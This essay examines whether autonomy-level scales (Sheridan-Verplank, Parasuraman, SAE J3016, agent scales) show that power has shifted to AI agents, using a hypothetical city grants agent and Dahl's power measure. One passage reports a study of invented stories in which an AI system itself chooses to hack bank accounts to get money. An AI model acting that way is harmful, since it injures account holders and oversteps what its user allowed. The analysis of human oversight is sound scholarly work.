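# Autonomy levels as a test of when power shifts to AI agents

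## What it means for power to shift to an agent

An autonomy level is a grade on a scale of how far a machine acts without a person's involvement. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published an early scale, with ten levels, in 1978. The car industry has one for automated driving, and since 2023 researchers have proposed several for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching records, sending letters or making payments. Judging whether a high grade is a sign that power has passed from people to the machine requires an account of what such a shift would be.

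In this hypothetical case, a city uses an AI agent to decide 1,000 emergency hardship grants a week for residents who cannot pay for rent, heating or food. One firm trained the language model. A vendor built the agent around it, wrote its standing instructions and connected it to the city's records and payment system. The city runs the agent and sets the eligibility rules, the budget and the agent's permissions. A supervising caseworker sees every decision on her screen and can reverse it before the money or the refusal letter goes out. In a 40-hour week, she has 2.4 minutes for each decision, but reading a file properly takes her 24 minutes, so she can read only 100 of the 1,000. Real governments are not far from this. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026) lists permits, benefits claims and document validation among the jobs agents are taking on.

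The firm that trained the model is the model developer and the vendor is the agent builder; both are designers. The city is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work and sets its permissions. The caseworker is the user, the person (or other agent) who gives the agent its task or supervises it while it runs. The applicants have none of these roles, which raises the question of who holds power over them.

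### A measure of power

Power over someone is the ability to change what happens to that person or what that person does. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), gave the idea a form that one can calculate with. A man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, although they all keep to the right, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who turns the same traffic left does have power over it. Dahl wrote the difference as

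$$M = P(B \text{ does } x \mid A \text{ acts}) - P(B \text{ does } x \mid A \text{ does not act})$$

Dahl's example was a student, Jones, who has a 1 percent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 percent, so M, Dahl's power over Jones's holiday reading, is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. When M is 0 there is no power relation, and when M is 1, A always brings about something that would never have happened otherwise. M is negative when A's request makes the requested act less likely, as with a son who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to mow the lawn. The measure does not depend on what A intends, so it can be applied to software even though people dispute whether software intends anything.

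Dahl's definition covers only relations among people, and only what B does. The grant case extends it in both respects. The smaller extension lets x be something that happens to the applicant, such as receiving the money. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) counts directly affecting someone's prospects as one of three ways of having power over them, along with changing their options and shaping their beliefs and desires, and gives the allocation of welfare as an example. The larger extension puts a machine in A's place, which is the matter in dispute.

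When the caseworker reverses a refusal, the applicant's chance of getting the grant goes from 0 to 1, so the caseworker has an M of 1 over at most 100 people a week. Suppose that 400 of the week's applications lack a document, and that the agent approves 70 percent of these if its instructions allow other evidence and 40 percent if they do not. By choosing the instruction, the agent builder has an M of 0.3 over 400 people. Dahl would not have given a general answer about which of the two has more power, because he saw no valid way to combine the change in probability, the number of people and the scope (the range of responses that A can affect) into one scale. He compared his power to make ten students turn up for a Friday exam with the New Haven police's power to stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. Someone has to decide first what to count. The builder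 has more power if we count grants changed (120 a week, against at most 100 for the caseworker), and the caseworker has more if we count certainty about a particular applicant.

Max Weber's older definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), adds resistance. He defines power as the probability that an actor can carry out "his own will despite resistance". Nobody can tell from the outcomes whether the city or the vendor controls the rule on missing documents until the two disagree about it. The sociologist Steven Lukes adds that power is a capacity its holder may never use. In *Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes, 2012), a written dialogue with the political scientist Clarissa Hayward, he also includes power that works through inaction and power whose effects nobody intended. On this view, a city that leaves a bad rule in place for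 a year has had power over the people the rule excluded.

### Holding power, exercising it, and serving as its means

The city holds power over the applicants even on a Sunday, when no decision goes out. Philip Pettit's account of domination, which *Digital Domination* (2025) applies to AI, likewise requires only that one party have the capacity to interfere in certain of another's choices, at will and with impunity. The city exercises its power when it sets a rule, changes one or knowingly leaves one in place. The agent might be only the means, which in Dahl's vocabulary is the activity that connects the base of an actor's power to the person subject to it. The base is whatever resources the actor can exploit, here the city's money and legal standing.

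M alone doesn't show whether an agent holds power or is the means by which someone else exercises it. On the 900 files that the caseworker never reads, an applicant's chance of a grant is about 1 if the agent approves and about 0 if it refuses. By this measure, the agent would be the most powerful party in the case. Dahl had met this problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by how well their votes predicted what the Senate would do. A senator who always guessed the majority's position and voted with it would rank first without influencing anyone. Dahl called this senator the chameleon. The same paper uses the term "satellite" for a senator who simply follows one powerful colleague and so gets the same rank as that colleague. An agent that applies the city's rules exactly is likewise a satellite of the city.

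Lazar's test for telling the cases apart is roughly that A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, A could have acted differently, and nobody else effectively controls A. A system that only runs pre-programmed rules fails this test, and the people subject to it are really subject to whoever put it in place. A system "perhaps" exercises power itself if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it works too fast, and on too many cases, for its designers or deployer to control it effectively.

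Most of the difficulty lies in the term "effective control", as Lazar's own examples show. He calls chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude pretty clear cases of systems exercising power over their users. But he also describes the refusals that OpenAI builds into its models as a way of using the model to govern users, which makes the model a means and OpenAI the holder of power. Both descriptions can be right if they concern different responses. The company controls whether the chatbot refuses a request for a celebrity's picture, but may not control what it tells a particular person about a divorce. So the question about the grants agent also has to be about a specific response. The agent could be a mere means when it checks an income limit and something more when it judges whether a hand-written letter from a landlord is believable.

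For power to shift to the agent, someone has to lose it and the agent has to gain it, and each needs its own evidence. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that people can lose it through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. The power people lose may also go to other people. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, described large public agencies where computing had displaced the officials who once used their own discretion on individual clients, and system analysts and software designers had become the key actors.

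### Power, liability and blame

Attribution of power is the judgement that a particular party, and not merely its instrument, holds or exercises the power in a case. It differs from legal liability (who must answer in law for a harm) and moral blame (who was at fault), and the three judgements could fall on different parties and all be correct. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses a woman who has no payslip, and she loses her flat. A court might hold the city liable because the decision is legally the city's. Her neighbours might blame the caseworker, whose name is on the letter. The agent builder, on the figures above, holds much of the power over applicants without documents.

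The caseworker's position is common. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of AI in workplaces, describes workers who become responsible for explaining or acting on AI outputs without the authority or support to do so well.

Experiments show that people's judgements of blame only loosely follow the facts about who did what. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants short stories in which a user and an AI system together cause bank accounts to be hacked, and asked for ratings from 0 to 100.

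| What happens in the story | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

In the first story, the gap between user and AI is about twice as wide for blame as for causation. The researchers then swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a person chose to hack. Participants rated the person's blame at about 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same choice. When the researchers added a developer who had skipped the safety tests, ratings of the AI barely changed but ratings of the user fell, even though the user in this story left the AI unsupervised. These are reactions to invented stories about bank theft, so the numbers should not be generalized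 far. But if people assign different blame for the same act depending on who or what does it, blame is poor evidence of who had the power. Liability has some of the same problem, since it normally requires that the defendant be a "but-for" cause of the injury (without the defendant, no injury), and Carro and Lagnado note that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense.

Hayward and Lukes disagree about whether power can exist without someone being responsible for its effects. Lukes thinks we locate power partly to assign responsibility, and that the powerful are those whom one can reasonably hold responsible for limits on other people's freedom. By that standard, an AI agent that nobody can sue or shame hardly counts as powerful. Hayward thinks this focus on responsibility misses too much. She takes up Lukes's example of housing in older American cities, where the separate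 choices of renters, buyers, lenders and planners help to shut out the poor and the racially oppressed. Lukes calls that part of the problem structural and reserves the word "power" for people who could have made a difference. Hayward answers that the study of power should include such constraints, because people can often change them even if nobody planned them. Lazar takes a third position, that exercising power requires a kind of agency much less demanding than moral agency or consciousness.

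Lazar's separation suits the grant case best. A city that wants fewer wrongful refusals needs to know whose choices would change them, whether or not anyone deserves blame. Finding that the agent exercises power also would not clear the people who set it up of blame. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility dissipates between an AI system and an office. They argue that these sinks result from decisions about how to design the technology and the institution, and that using AI does not make them inevitable.

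### Autonomy, agency and capability

Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without another party's involvement, so a statement about autonomy is incomplete unless it names that party. The grants agent acts on 900 files a week without the caseworker, but it may be following, line by line, a rule that the city wrote last month. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which has one of the best-developed scales for agents, defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without the user's involvement.

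They distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention (in a loose sense that covers software) and carry it out. Agency depends heavily on the tools an agent has. In their example, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. Capability is what a system can do, regardless of its permissions. The model inside the grants agent could probably draft the city's whole welfare budget, though nobody has asked it to.

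None of the three is the same as power. A very intelligent model has no effect on the applicants if it isn't connected to the payment system. But a simple program that is connected, with a fixed list of rules and no ability to learn, could refuse all 1,000 of them by Monday evening while being fully autonomous from the caseworker.

### What a usable test must do

An autonomy level serves as a test when someone reads it as evidence that power has shifted to an agent. Such a test has five requirements.

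1. It compares the agent with the right party. The grants agent can be independent of the caseworker and wholly dependent on the agent builder. Even the word "user" can send a rater to the wrong place: Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request for the agent's services, and in the grant case that could be the applicant.

2. It has a threshold that someone can justify. Control comes in degrees, so a test needs a reason for placing the line between instrument and holder at one point and not another. Carro and Lagnado's participants changed their ratings sharply once the AI chose the means, and hardly at all when it chose the goal as well. That records where intuition puts the line, which is not yet a reason for putting it there.

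3. Different raters get the same result. This is harder than it sounds, because people see autonomy wherever a configuration leaves a choice open. A participant in *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions, had scheduled her companion's wake-ups herself, but held that "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment". An engineer looking at the same software might credit the choice to the prompt.

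4. Nobody can pass it, or escape it, by relabelling. The city could change the caseworker's title from "observer" to "approver" and give her a button that approves the whole queue. If the agent's level drops while every applicant's chances stay as they were, the level was measuring the title.

5. It tracks actual control, or real authority as opposed to the formal right to decide. Dahl imagined the president of an XYZ Corporation whose every announcement secures the top officials' compliance at once. On investigation, the head of the sales department turns out to have put each new policy to him first.

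No existing scale was likely to meet all five, because their makers had other purposes. Feng and colleagues wrote theirs to help developers choose how much to involve the user, and a scale can do that well even if it ignores the designers' own control and so fails as a test of power. Dahl ended his paper with an argument between a theorist and a strict "operationalist", who wants to drop the concept of power because every practical measure distorts it. The theorist answers that researchers may have to use defective measures, but that keeping the concept will at least let them know how those measures are defective.

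## The automation levels of Sheridan, Verplank and Parasuraman

By the 1970s, commercial divers were working at depths that put their lives at serious risk, and engineers wanted to replace them with teleoperators, machines with sensors and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report for the US Navy, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how a person and a computer could divide that control.

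Such a machine was hard to steer by hand because a vehicle without a cable has to send its pictures by sound, which takes about a second to cross 1,500 metres of water. An operator who turned the vehicle at that distance waited at least two seconds to see anything happen, and the pictures came slowly because sound carries so little data. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank proposed drawing a prediction of the vehicle's movement over the slow pictures. In simulations, this gave operators good control in conditions that otherwise made control practically impossible. Until then, untethered vehicles had done little more than follow simple programmed paths or head for a target.

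Nobody could yet build a robot that did the whole job alone, so the MIT laboratory where both men worked turned to supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, use this term for an arrangement in which a person sets the starting conditions for a computer, monitors it and adjusts it now and then, while the computer does the moment-to-moment sensing and acting. They compare the computer to a knowledgeable member of staff. T. L. Brooks, who was writing a thesis at the laboratory, built such a system, called SUPERMAN, to control a mechanical arm. To have the arm take a nut off a bolt, the operator guided it to the nut and gave it a short program. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the nut resisted with more than a set force, it was still on the bolt, so the arm let go and repeated the steps. The operator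 could take back control of the arm at any time by pulling on the control stick.

### The ten levels

The ten levels rank how much of a job an operator leaves to the computer. The operator is the person supervising the machine, like the caseworker in the grant case. The table follows the version that later writers usually quote, from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*.

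| Level | Who proposes | Who chooses | Who can stop the action | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Operator | Operator | Nothing from the computer |
| 2 | Computer, listing every option | Operator | Operator | All the options |
| 3 | Computer, listing a few options | Operator | Operator | The short list |
| 4 | Computer, suggesting one option | Operator | Operator | The one suggestion |
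| 5 | Computer | Computer, if the operator approves | Operator, by not approving | The proposal, before anything happens |
| 6 | Computer | Computer | Operator, by objecting within a set time | The plan, before it happens |
| 7 | Computer | Computer | Not the operator | What the computer did, every time |
| 8 | Computer | Computer | Not the operator | What the computer did, if the operator asks |
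| 9 | Computer | Computer | Not the operator | What the computer did, if the computer decides to report it |
| 10 | Computer | Computer | Not the operator | Nothing |

In the 1978 wording of level 10, the computer also decided whether to do the job at all, and it might still report to the operator if it decided that the operator should know.

If the operator does nothing, the machine waits at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6. If the city ran its agent at level 5, the caseworker would either release only the 100 decisions a week she has time to check, leaving 900 people waiting, or start approving files she hadn't read. The city runs it at level 6, so every decision goes out whether or not she has read the file.

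The operator loses the veto between levels 6 and 7. On Dahl's measure, the caseworker's power over an applicant whose file she reads falls from 1 to 0, because nothing she does affects that decision. That is a good reason to draw a line there if we want to know when the user loses power over a decision. Levels 7 to 10 differ only in what she finds out afterwards. That information may help her get later decisions changed, but it won't help the current applicant unless someone can undo what the agent did.

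Power can shift away from the operator even at levels 2 to 4, which look harmless because the operator makes the choice. Suppose a resident might qualify for twelve kinds of help and the agent shows the caseworker three. She chooses freely among the three and never considers the other nine. The agent is at level 3, near the manual end of the scale, yet the ranking that produced the short list has ruled out most of the help the resident might have received. The level doesn't show whether that power belongs to the agent or to whoever wrote the ranking.

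A level describes one decision step. With SUPERMAN, the operator picked the nut unaided, which is level 1, while the arm decided by itself whether to give the nut another turn. Later users of the scale often assigned one level to a whole machine. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, described Sheridan's scheme as a vocabulary for the state of interaction at a given moment in a mission. "A level 6 agent" is therefore shorthand, and the speaker should be able to name the step at level 6.

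### Four functions, each with its own level

The ten descriptions are mostly about choosing an action, but a machine also does work before and after that choice. Parasuraman and colleagues split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The grants agent opens the applicant's records (acquiring), works out whether her income is under the limit and whether her landlord's letter is believable (analysing), grants or refuses the application (choosing), and sends the money or a refusal letter (acting). Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic.

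They meant the model to help designers decide what to automate and how far. The designer picks the functions to automate, gives each a provisional level, and considers how that level would affect the performance of the people working with the machine. The primary criteria are how heavy their workload would be, how well they would follow what was going on, whether they would rely on the machine too much, and whether they would lose their skills. If these effects would be bad, the designer changes the level and evaluates it again. Secondary criteria include how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be.

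Suppose the grants agent makes mistakes in 2 percent of cases, or 20 a week, at whichever function is automatic. If it opens the wrong record and the caseworker loses ten minutes each time, she loses 200 minutes a week. If it wrongly refuses 20 applications, up to 20 families could lose their homes. Even with the same error rate, a designer could reasonably let the agent fetch records almost fully automatically and bring refusals down to level 5, where none goes out without approval. But because the criteria are about performance and error, a level could satisfy all of them and still take a decision away from the person who had the right to make it.

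The middle column below shows what the full profile of the grants agent might look like, and the right-hand column describes a second agent that the city could have bought. The ten descriptions were written for the function of choosing, so they fit the other functions only loosely.

| Function | The city's agent | The second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring | 9: opens the records it selects, and reports this only if it judges that it should | 6: names the records it will open, and opens them unless the caseworker objects |
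| Analysing | 8: shows its working if she asks | 7: always shows its working |
| Choosing | 6: grants or refuses unless she objects in time | 9: grants or refuses, and reports this only if it judges that it should |
| Acting | 7: sends the money or letter and always reports it | 8: sends the money or letter and reports it if she asks |

Both agents average 7.5, with a highest level of 9 and a lowest of 6, so they would have the same autonomy level whether it was defined as the average, the highest or the lowest. But the caseworker can stop every refusal by the city's agent, if there is time, and can't stop any by the second agent.

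The profile also shows a weakness in the caseworker's veto. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 applicants sent a letter that is in a database the agent didn't open. If she reads 100 files at random, about five will be from these applicants. She will probably uphold the refusals, because the files on her screen contain no evidence in the applicants' favor. Her veto over the choice depends on the information she receives, and the agent is at level 9 for that.

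### The case against levels

The US military used Sheridan's levels as successive milestones in developing unmanned vehicles. The Defense Science Board reviewed many such schemes and advised the Department of Defense to abandon them. It argued that they focused attention on the computer instead of its joint work with the operator, and that they wrongly implied that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission. A vehicle may navigate by itself while a person controls its sensors. The Board also thought that designing for the next level, instead of for what people and machines could do together, produced brittle systems that needed extra staff to make up for their shortcomings. It reported that 170 people might support a single combat air patrol by unmanned aircraft.

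Much of this is an objection to the ladder. The Board itself said that people often misread Sheridan's scheme, and the four-function model had already allowed for a machine that is at several levels at once. The Board's point about rank is harder to answer, because the ten levels include only one human. The framework it proposed instead separates the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander, because each can hand different work to a computer. In the grant case, the ten levels leave out the manager who decides how many caseworkers to employ, and so how much time each has to object.

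Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, supported the Board and added the more basic complaint that "autonomy" has two meanings. It can mean self-sufficiency (being able to manage without help) or self-directedness (freedom from outside control). NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. A large team of engineers micromanaged them because a mistake would have been so expensive. People have trusted a machine too much when it is free to act but not competent. The ten levels mainly grade self-directedness, which matters more for judging who has power over the applicants, so a high level is not a sign of great competence.

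They also argued that the levels are not always in order. For example, a caseworker who has to ask (level 8) might ask about 2 percent of decisions, while an agent that reports when it sees fit (level 9) might tell her about 95 percent, so she would know far more at the higher level. The levels are in order when ranked by who controls the flow of information, but not when ranked by how much information arrives. Raters who don't say which ranking they mean will disagree.

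Another objection is that dividing tasks between machine and person misses how much each needs the other. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, complained that approaches from supervisory control to adjustable autonomy all relied on levels to judge the machine and allocate tasks. They wanted designers to start from interdependence, and Johnson made the same argument in 2017. For example, the caseworker can telephone a landlord and the agent can find the landlord's number in a pile of documents, but a designer who assigns "checking evidence" to one of them may get neither. This is good advice for designing a system, but it still matters who holds the veto, because the caseworker and the agent may still disagree about the landlord's letter after the call.

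Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argued that more automation need not mean less human control. He put the two on separate axes and recommended that designers usually aim for high levels of both. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated and lets the surgeon make finer cuts than an unaided hand could. Airbags and pacemakers have high automation and low human control because nobody has time to intervene. Playing the piano involves high human control and low automation, while a land mine is low in both.

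For a single decision step, though, the trade-off that Shneiderman rejects does exist, because the refusal letter either waits for the caseworker's approval or doesn't. The surgical robot avoids the trade-off because the surgeon decides where to cut and the machine steadies the instrument. The four-function model can describe this as a low level of automation for choosing and a high level for acting. Shneiderman's second axis adds something the ten levels don't include, which is control that people exercise in advance, through settings and limits, without approving each action.

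These disputes were the subject of a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. David Kaber, who had helped to develop another scale of levels in the 1990s, wrote the opening paper. He accepted that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results, but he wanted to keep and refine the levels because he thought they were handy and researchers had nothing better to offer designers. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that he also noted the criticism that levels do not identify who is responsible for what a system does.

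Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, replied that there had been 65 years to prove the idea, and that the evidence for its predictions came mostly from students doing laboratory tasks. They also reported that several airlines had written policies defining levels of cockpit automation as a simple hierarchy. The airlines dropped the hierarchy after some experience, because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, in combinations that have no natural order. Jamieson and Skraaning also described a petroleum engineers' workshop in 2014, where a speaker who had been studying levels for drilling equipment asked whether anyone in the room found them useful, and nobody did.

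Mica Endsley defended levels as a central part of design. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others would meet some of Kaber's concerns. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, still called for better descriptions of how people respond to each level. Sheridan seems to have been less attached to the scheme than some of its users. In 2000 he wrote, in a remark Shneiderman quotes, that people had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected".

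Jamieson and Skraaning have the stronger argument about prediction. But someone judging where power lies needs the level to describe correctly what the caseworker can still stop, not to predict how well she will perform, and it does this well for one decision at a time. The airlines' experience also applies here, because it is evidence that a single number for a whole system can be meaningless even to the people who operate it.

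### The party missing from the scale

The scale covers two parties, the operator and the computer. Suppose the agent builder changes the instruction on missing documents so that the agent no longer accepts other evidence. On the figures used earlier, 120 people a week who would have received a grant now get a refusal. The agent stays at level 6 because the caseworker has the same veto as before.

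People also choose the agent's level. The builder or the city could cut the time for objections from a day to a minute and keep the agent at level 6, or remove the "reverse" button and move it to level 7. Without the button, the caseworker would lose her veto, and the higher level would correctly reflect that loss. But it would be odd to say the agent had taken the power from her, since a person removed the button and could put it back. Bradshaw and colleagues observe that only people decide how to delegate authority to machines.

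Designers can take control away from operators without changing the physical controls. Shneiderman writes that the designers of an automatic flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX believed it could not fail. The manual did not mention it, and pilots were not trained to override it. A pilot who doesn't know a system exists cannot veto its actions, whatever automation level its designers intended.

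The Defense Science Board went further and held that designers fix an unmanned vehicle's independence, because its information, computing time and algorithms limit what it can do. But these limits don't settle how independent the vehicle is. The programmer of a chess computer sets all of them and may still be unable to predict its next move, and may lose to it. The Board's report also praised troops for using unmanned systems in ways the engineers never anticipated. Judging how much control designers have within these limits takes separate evidence, which an autonomy level doesn't provide.

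A system can be at a high automation level without holding power. A buried land mine, for example, is at level 10 because it goes off without proposing anything, waiting for approval or reporting to anyone. But whoever laid the mine holds the power over the people who walk across the field, even if that person can no longer stop it.

Rating the agent again with its builder in the operator's place doesn't repair the scale, because the ten levels cover only intervention in single decisions. In the grant case, the builder doesn't see individual applications, approves none of them, can't stop any particular refusal and hears nothing about it afterwards. Measured against the builder, the agent is therefore at level 10. Yet the builder changes more outcomes than the caseworker can, by choosing the agent's instruction before any of the applications arrive.

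## The SAE driving levels

The car industry's scale grades a machine by which parts of one task, driving, it does. SAE International, an association of engineers, first published the scale in 2014 as standard J3016. SAE took most of the levels from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added one for cars that can drive anywhere. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a joint edition with the International Organization for Standardization, gives the procedure for assigning a level.

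Driving here means the moment-to-moment work of steering, accelerating, braking, signalling, watching the road and responding to it, and planning manoeuvres such as overtaking. It excludes deciding whether, when and where to travel. If a car takes its owner to an address she typed in, the car has done all of the driving even though she chose the trip.

### How a feature gets its level

A rater first asks whether the feature continuously controls steering or speed while responding to what happens on the road. Automatic emergency braking is at level 0 because it acts only for a moment. Conventional cruise control is also at level 0, because it holds its speed whatever the car in front does. A feature that meets the test for either steering or speed is at level 1, and one that meets it for both at once is at level 2.

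The levels also differ in who watches the road. At level 2, the driver still has to notice and deal with hazards that the feature misses. A feature that does all the watching and responding itself is at level 3 or above.

The rater then asks who takes over when something breaks, or when the car is about to leave the conditions the feature can handle. At level 3, a person in the car (or at a remote station) has to be ready to drive. At levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to bring the car to a stable stop without help, for example on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on. A level 4 feature works only in stated conditions, such as particular roads, speeds, weather or hours, while a level 5 feature works wherever a typically skilled person could drive.

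| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over after a failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person on call | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Anywhere a person could drive |

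Mercedes-Benz is launching MB.Drive Assist Pro in the United States, starting with early access in some Californian cities in December 2026, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. It assists the driver from the start of a trip to the destination, so it has to handle steering and speed together, which takes it to level 2. It goes no higher because Mercedes offers it as driver assistance, which leaves the driver to watch the road and correct its mistakes. The driver is still driving if the feature fails, so there is no question of who takes over.

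An earlier Mercedes feature, Drive Pilot, also steers and controls speed, but The Autopian's *Level 3 Autonomy Is Confusing Garbage* explains that the person in the driver's seat of a car with this kind of system does not always have to pay attention. Drive Pilot is level 3 because the system monitors the road itself. It is no higher because it relies on that person to take over if prompted.

Drive Pilot's higher level doesn't make it more capable than Assist Pro. One of the standard's examples of a level 3 feature drives only in dense motorway traffic, while Assist Pro helps with whole trips through a city. SAE International warns that its levels do not rank features by merit or technical sophistication.

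The September 2026 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* keeps the six levels and still defines them by the role each party is supposed to have, but its short descriptions are new. Level 3, formerly "conditional driving automation", is now described as a feature that drives in stated conditions but needs a person to drive after an alert or an obvious fault in the car. At level 4, formerly "high driving automation", human driving is "not needed to mitigate risk". The new descriptions specify what is left for a person to do, which is closer to what someone judging power needs to know than the increasing amounts of automation suggested by the old names.

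### Features, intentions and the word "autonomous"

SAE levels apply to features because one car can have several features at different levels. SAE International describes a car with cruise control that adapts to traffic (level 1), motorway assistance (level 2), a traffic-jam feature (level 3) and automatic valet parking (level 4). When all of these are off, the car is at level 0. Over one journey, a person who stays in the driver's seat could be the driver, then on call to take over, then a passenger. If the car hits a cyclist, an investigator has to find out which feature was on at that moment to determine who was driving. Calling a car "level 4" is therefore imprecise for the same reason as calling an agent "level 6".

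The maker assigns the level. SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could establish it, because the level describes what the maker intends the feature and the person to do, as shown by the design and the user instructions. A person on call at level 3 who falls asleep is still on call. A prototype intended for level 4 is at level 4 even while a safety driver sits ready to take the wheel. Critics object that such a prototype is in practice no higher than level 3 as long as it needs the safety driver.

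J3016 gives the nominal level, which is the level a system is supposed to have, while the critics are describing the level in use, which is the level at which it operates in practice. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the scale, treats the level and the operating conditions together as a promise that the developer makes to the public. This is a good way to read the nominal level, and someone investigating a crash would want to know what was promised. But the promise is weak evidence of who had power, because the maker can change it without changing the car. For example, a maker could turn a planned level 3 feature into a level 2 one by adding an instruction to watch the road at all times, while keeping the same software.

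SAE International advises against calling any of these systems "autonomous", for several reasons:

- Researchers in robotics used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. Popular usage stretched it until it meant the same as "automated". That hides whether a vehicle depends on outside parties for data or other important functions, in which case SAE would call it "cooperative".
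- People don't agree on which levels the word covers. Some reserve it for level 5, others use it for every level, and some American state laws apply it roughly from level 3 upwards.
- In law, autonomy means self-government. SAE says that even the most advanced driving systems don't govern themselves, because they run on algorithms and obey their users' commands.

The appeal to algorithms is the weakest part of this argument, as the chess computer example shows. The point about commands is stronger, because a car at level 5, the top of the scale, needs nobody to drive or watch it but still goes where its user sends it. A car can therefore be independent of a driver and still obey the person who ordered the trip. SAE's preferred word, "automated", does not imply that the car is outside anyone's control.

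### The level 3 takeover

The main division in SAE International's one-page chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), is between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, a person is driving even when her feet are off the pedals. From level 3 up, a person in the driver's seat isn't driving, though at level 3 she may have to take over at short notice.

While the feature is driving, SAE International doesn't expect the person in the driver's seat to watch the road. She does have to be receptive, as people notice a fire alarm without listening for one. When the feature reaches its limits, it issues a request to intervene, keeps driving for at least several seconds, and then switches off. She has to look up, understand the traffic and take the wheel before it does. At 120 km/h, a car covers 333 metres in ten seconds.

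Critics of level 3 ask what happens if she doesn't. They compare several designs for the request, using Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels to describe the decision to hand back the car. In the plain design, the system switches off when the driver takes over or when the time runs out. Let $p$ be the probability that she takes over in time, $a$ the benefit if she does, and $c$ the cost of a moving car that nobody is driving. The expected value of the plain design is

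$$U_{\text{plain}} = pa - (1-p)c$$

In another design, the system hands over only once the driver has taken the wheel, which corresponds to level 5 of the ten. If she doesn't, it keeps control and tries to stop the car safely, with benefit $b$:

$$U_{\text{keep}} = pa + (1-p)b$$

The difference is $(1-p)(b+c)$, which is positive whenever she might not respond. A compromise, at level 6 of the ten, gives her a button for refusing the handover. If she presses it with probability $v$, this design is better than the plain one by $v(b+c)$. Suppose 950 drivers out of 1,000 take over when asked, 30 would press the button and 20 are asleep. The plain design leaves 50 cars with nobody driving. The button reduces this to 20, and the design that keeps control reduces it to none, provided the system can still steer and brake.

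The comparison assumes that drivers respond equally often to every design. They might respond less often if they knew the car would handle the situation without them, which would matter if a driver's takeover were much better than an automatic stop. Critics also considered having the car slow down as it issues the request, which gives the driver more time. This helps the plain design, but because slowing down encourages the driver to take over, it helps the design that keeps control only if the driver is more dependable in an emergency than the system.

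Critics of the 2016 edition concluded that level 3 was not a sensible target for engineers unless SAE changed its definition, and that a level was missing between 3 and 4. SAE has since partly addressed these criticisms. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists a clearer distinction between levels 3 and 4 among that year's main changes. The SAE International text of 2021 classes as level 4 a motorway feature that alerts the driver near the end of its route and stops safely by itself if she ignores the alert, which fills much of the gap. The text also allows a level 3 car to have a backup that stops it in its lane if nobody responds, but doesn't require one, and treats the backup as outside the scale. If the driver is asleep, one level 3 car may therefore stop while another keeps going with nobody in charge.

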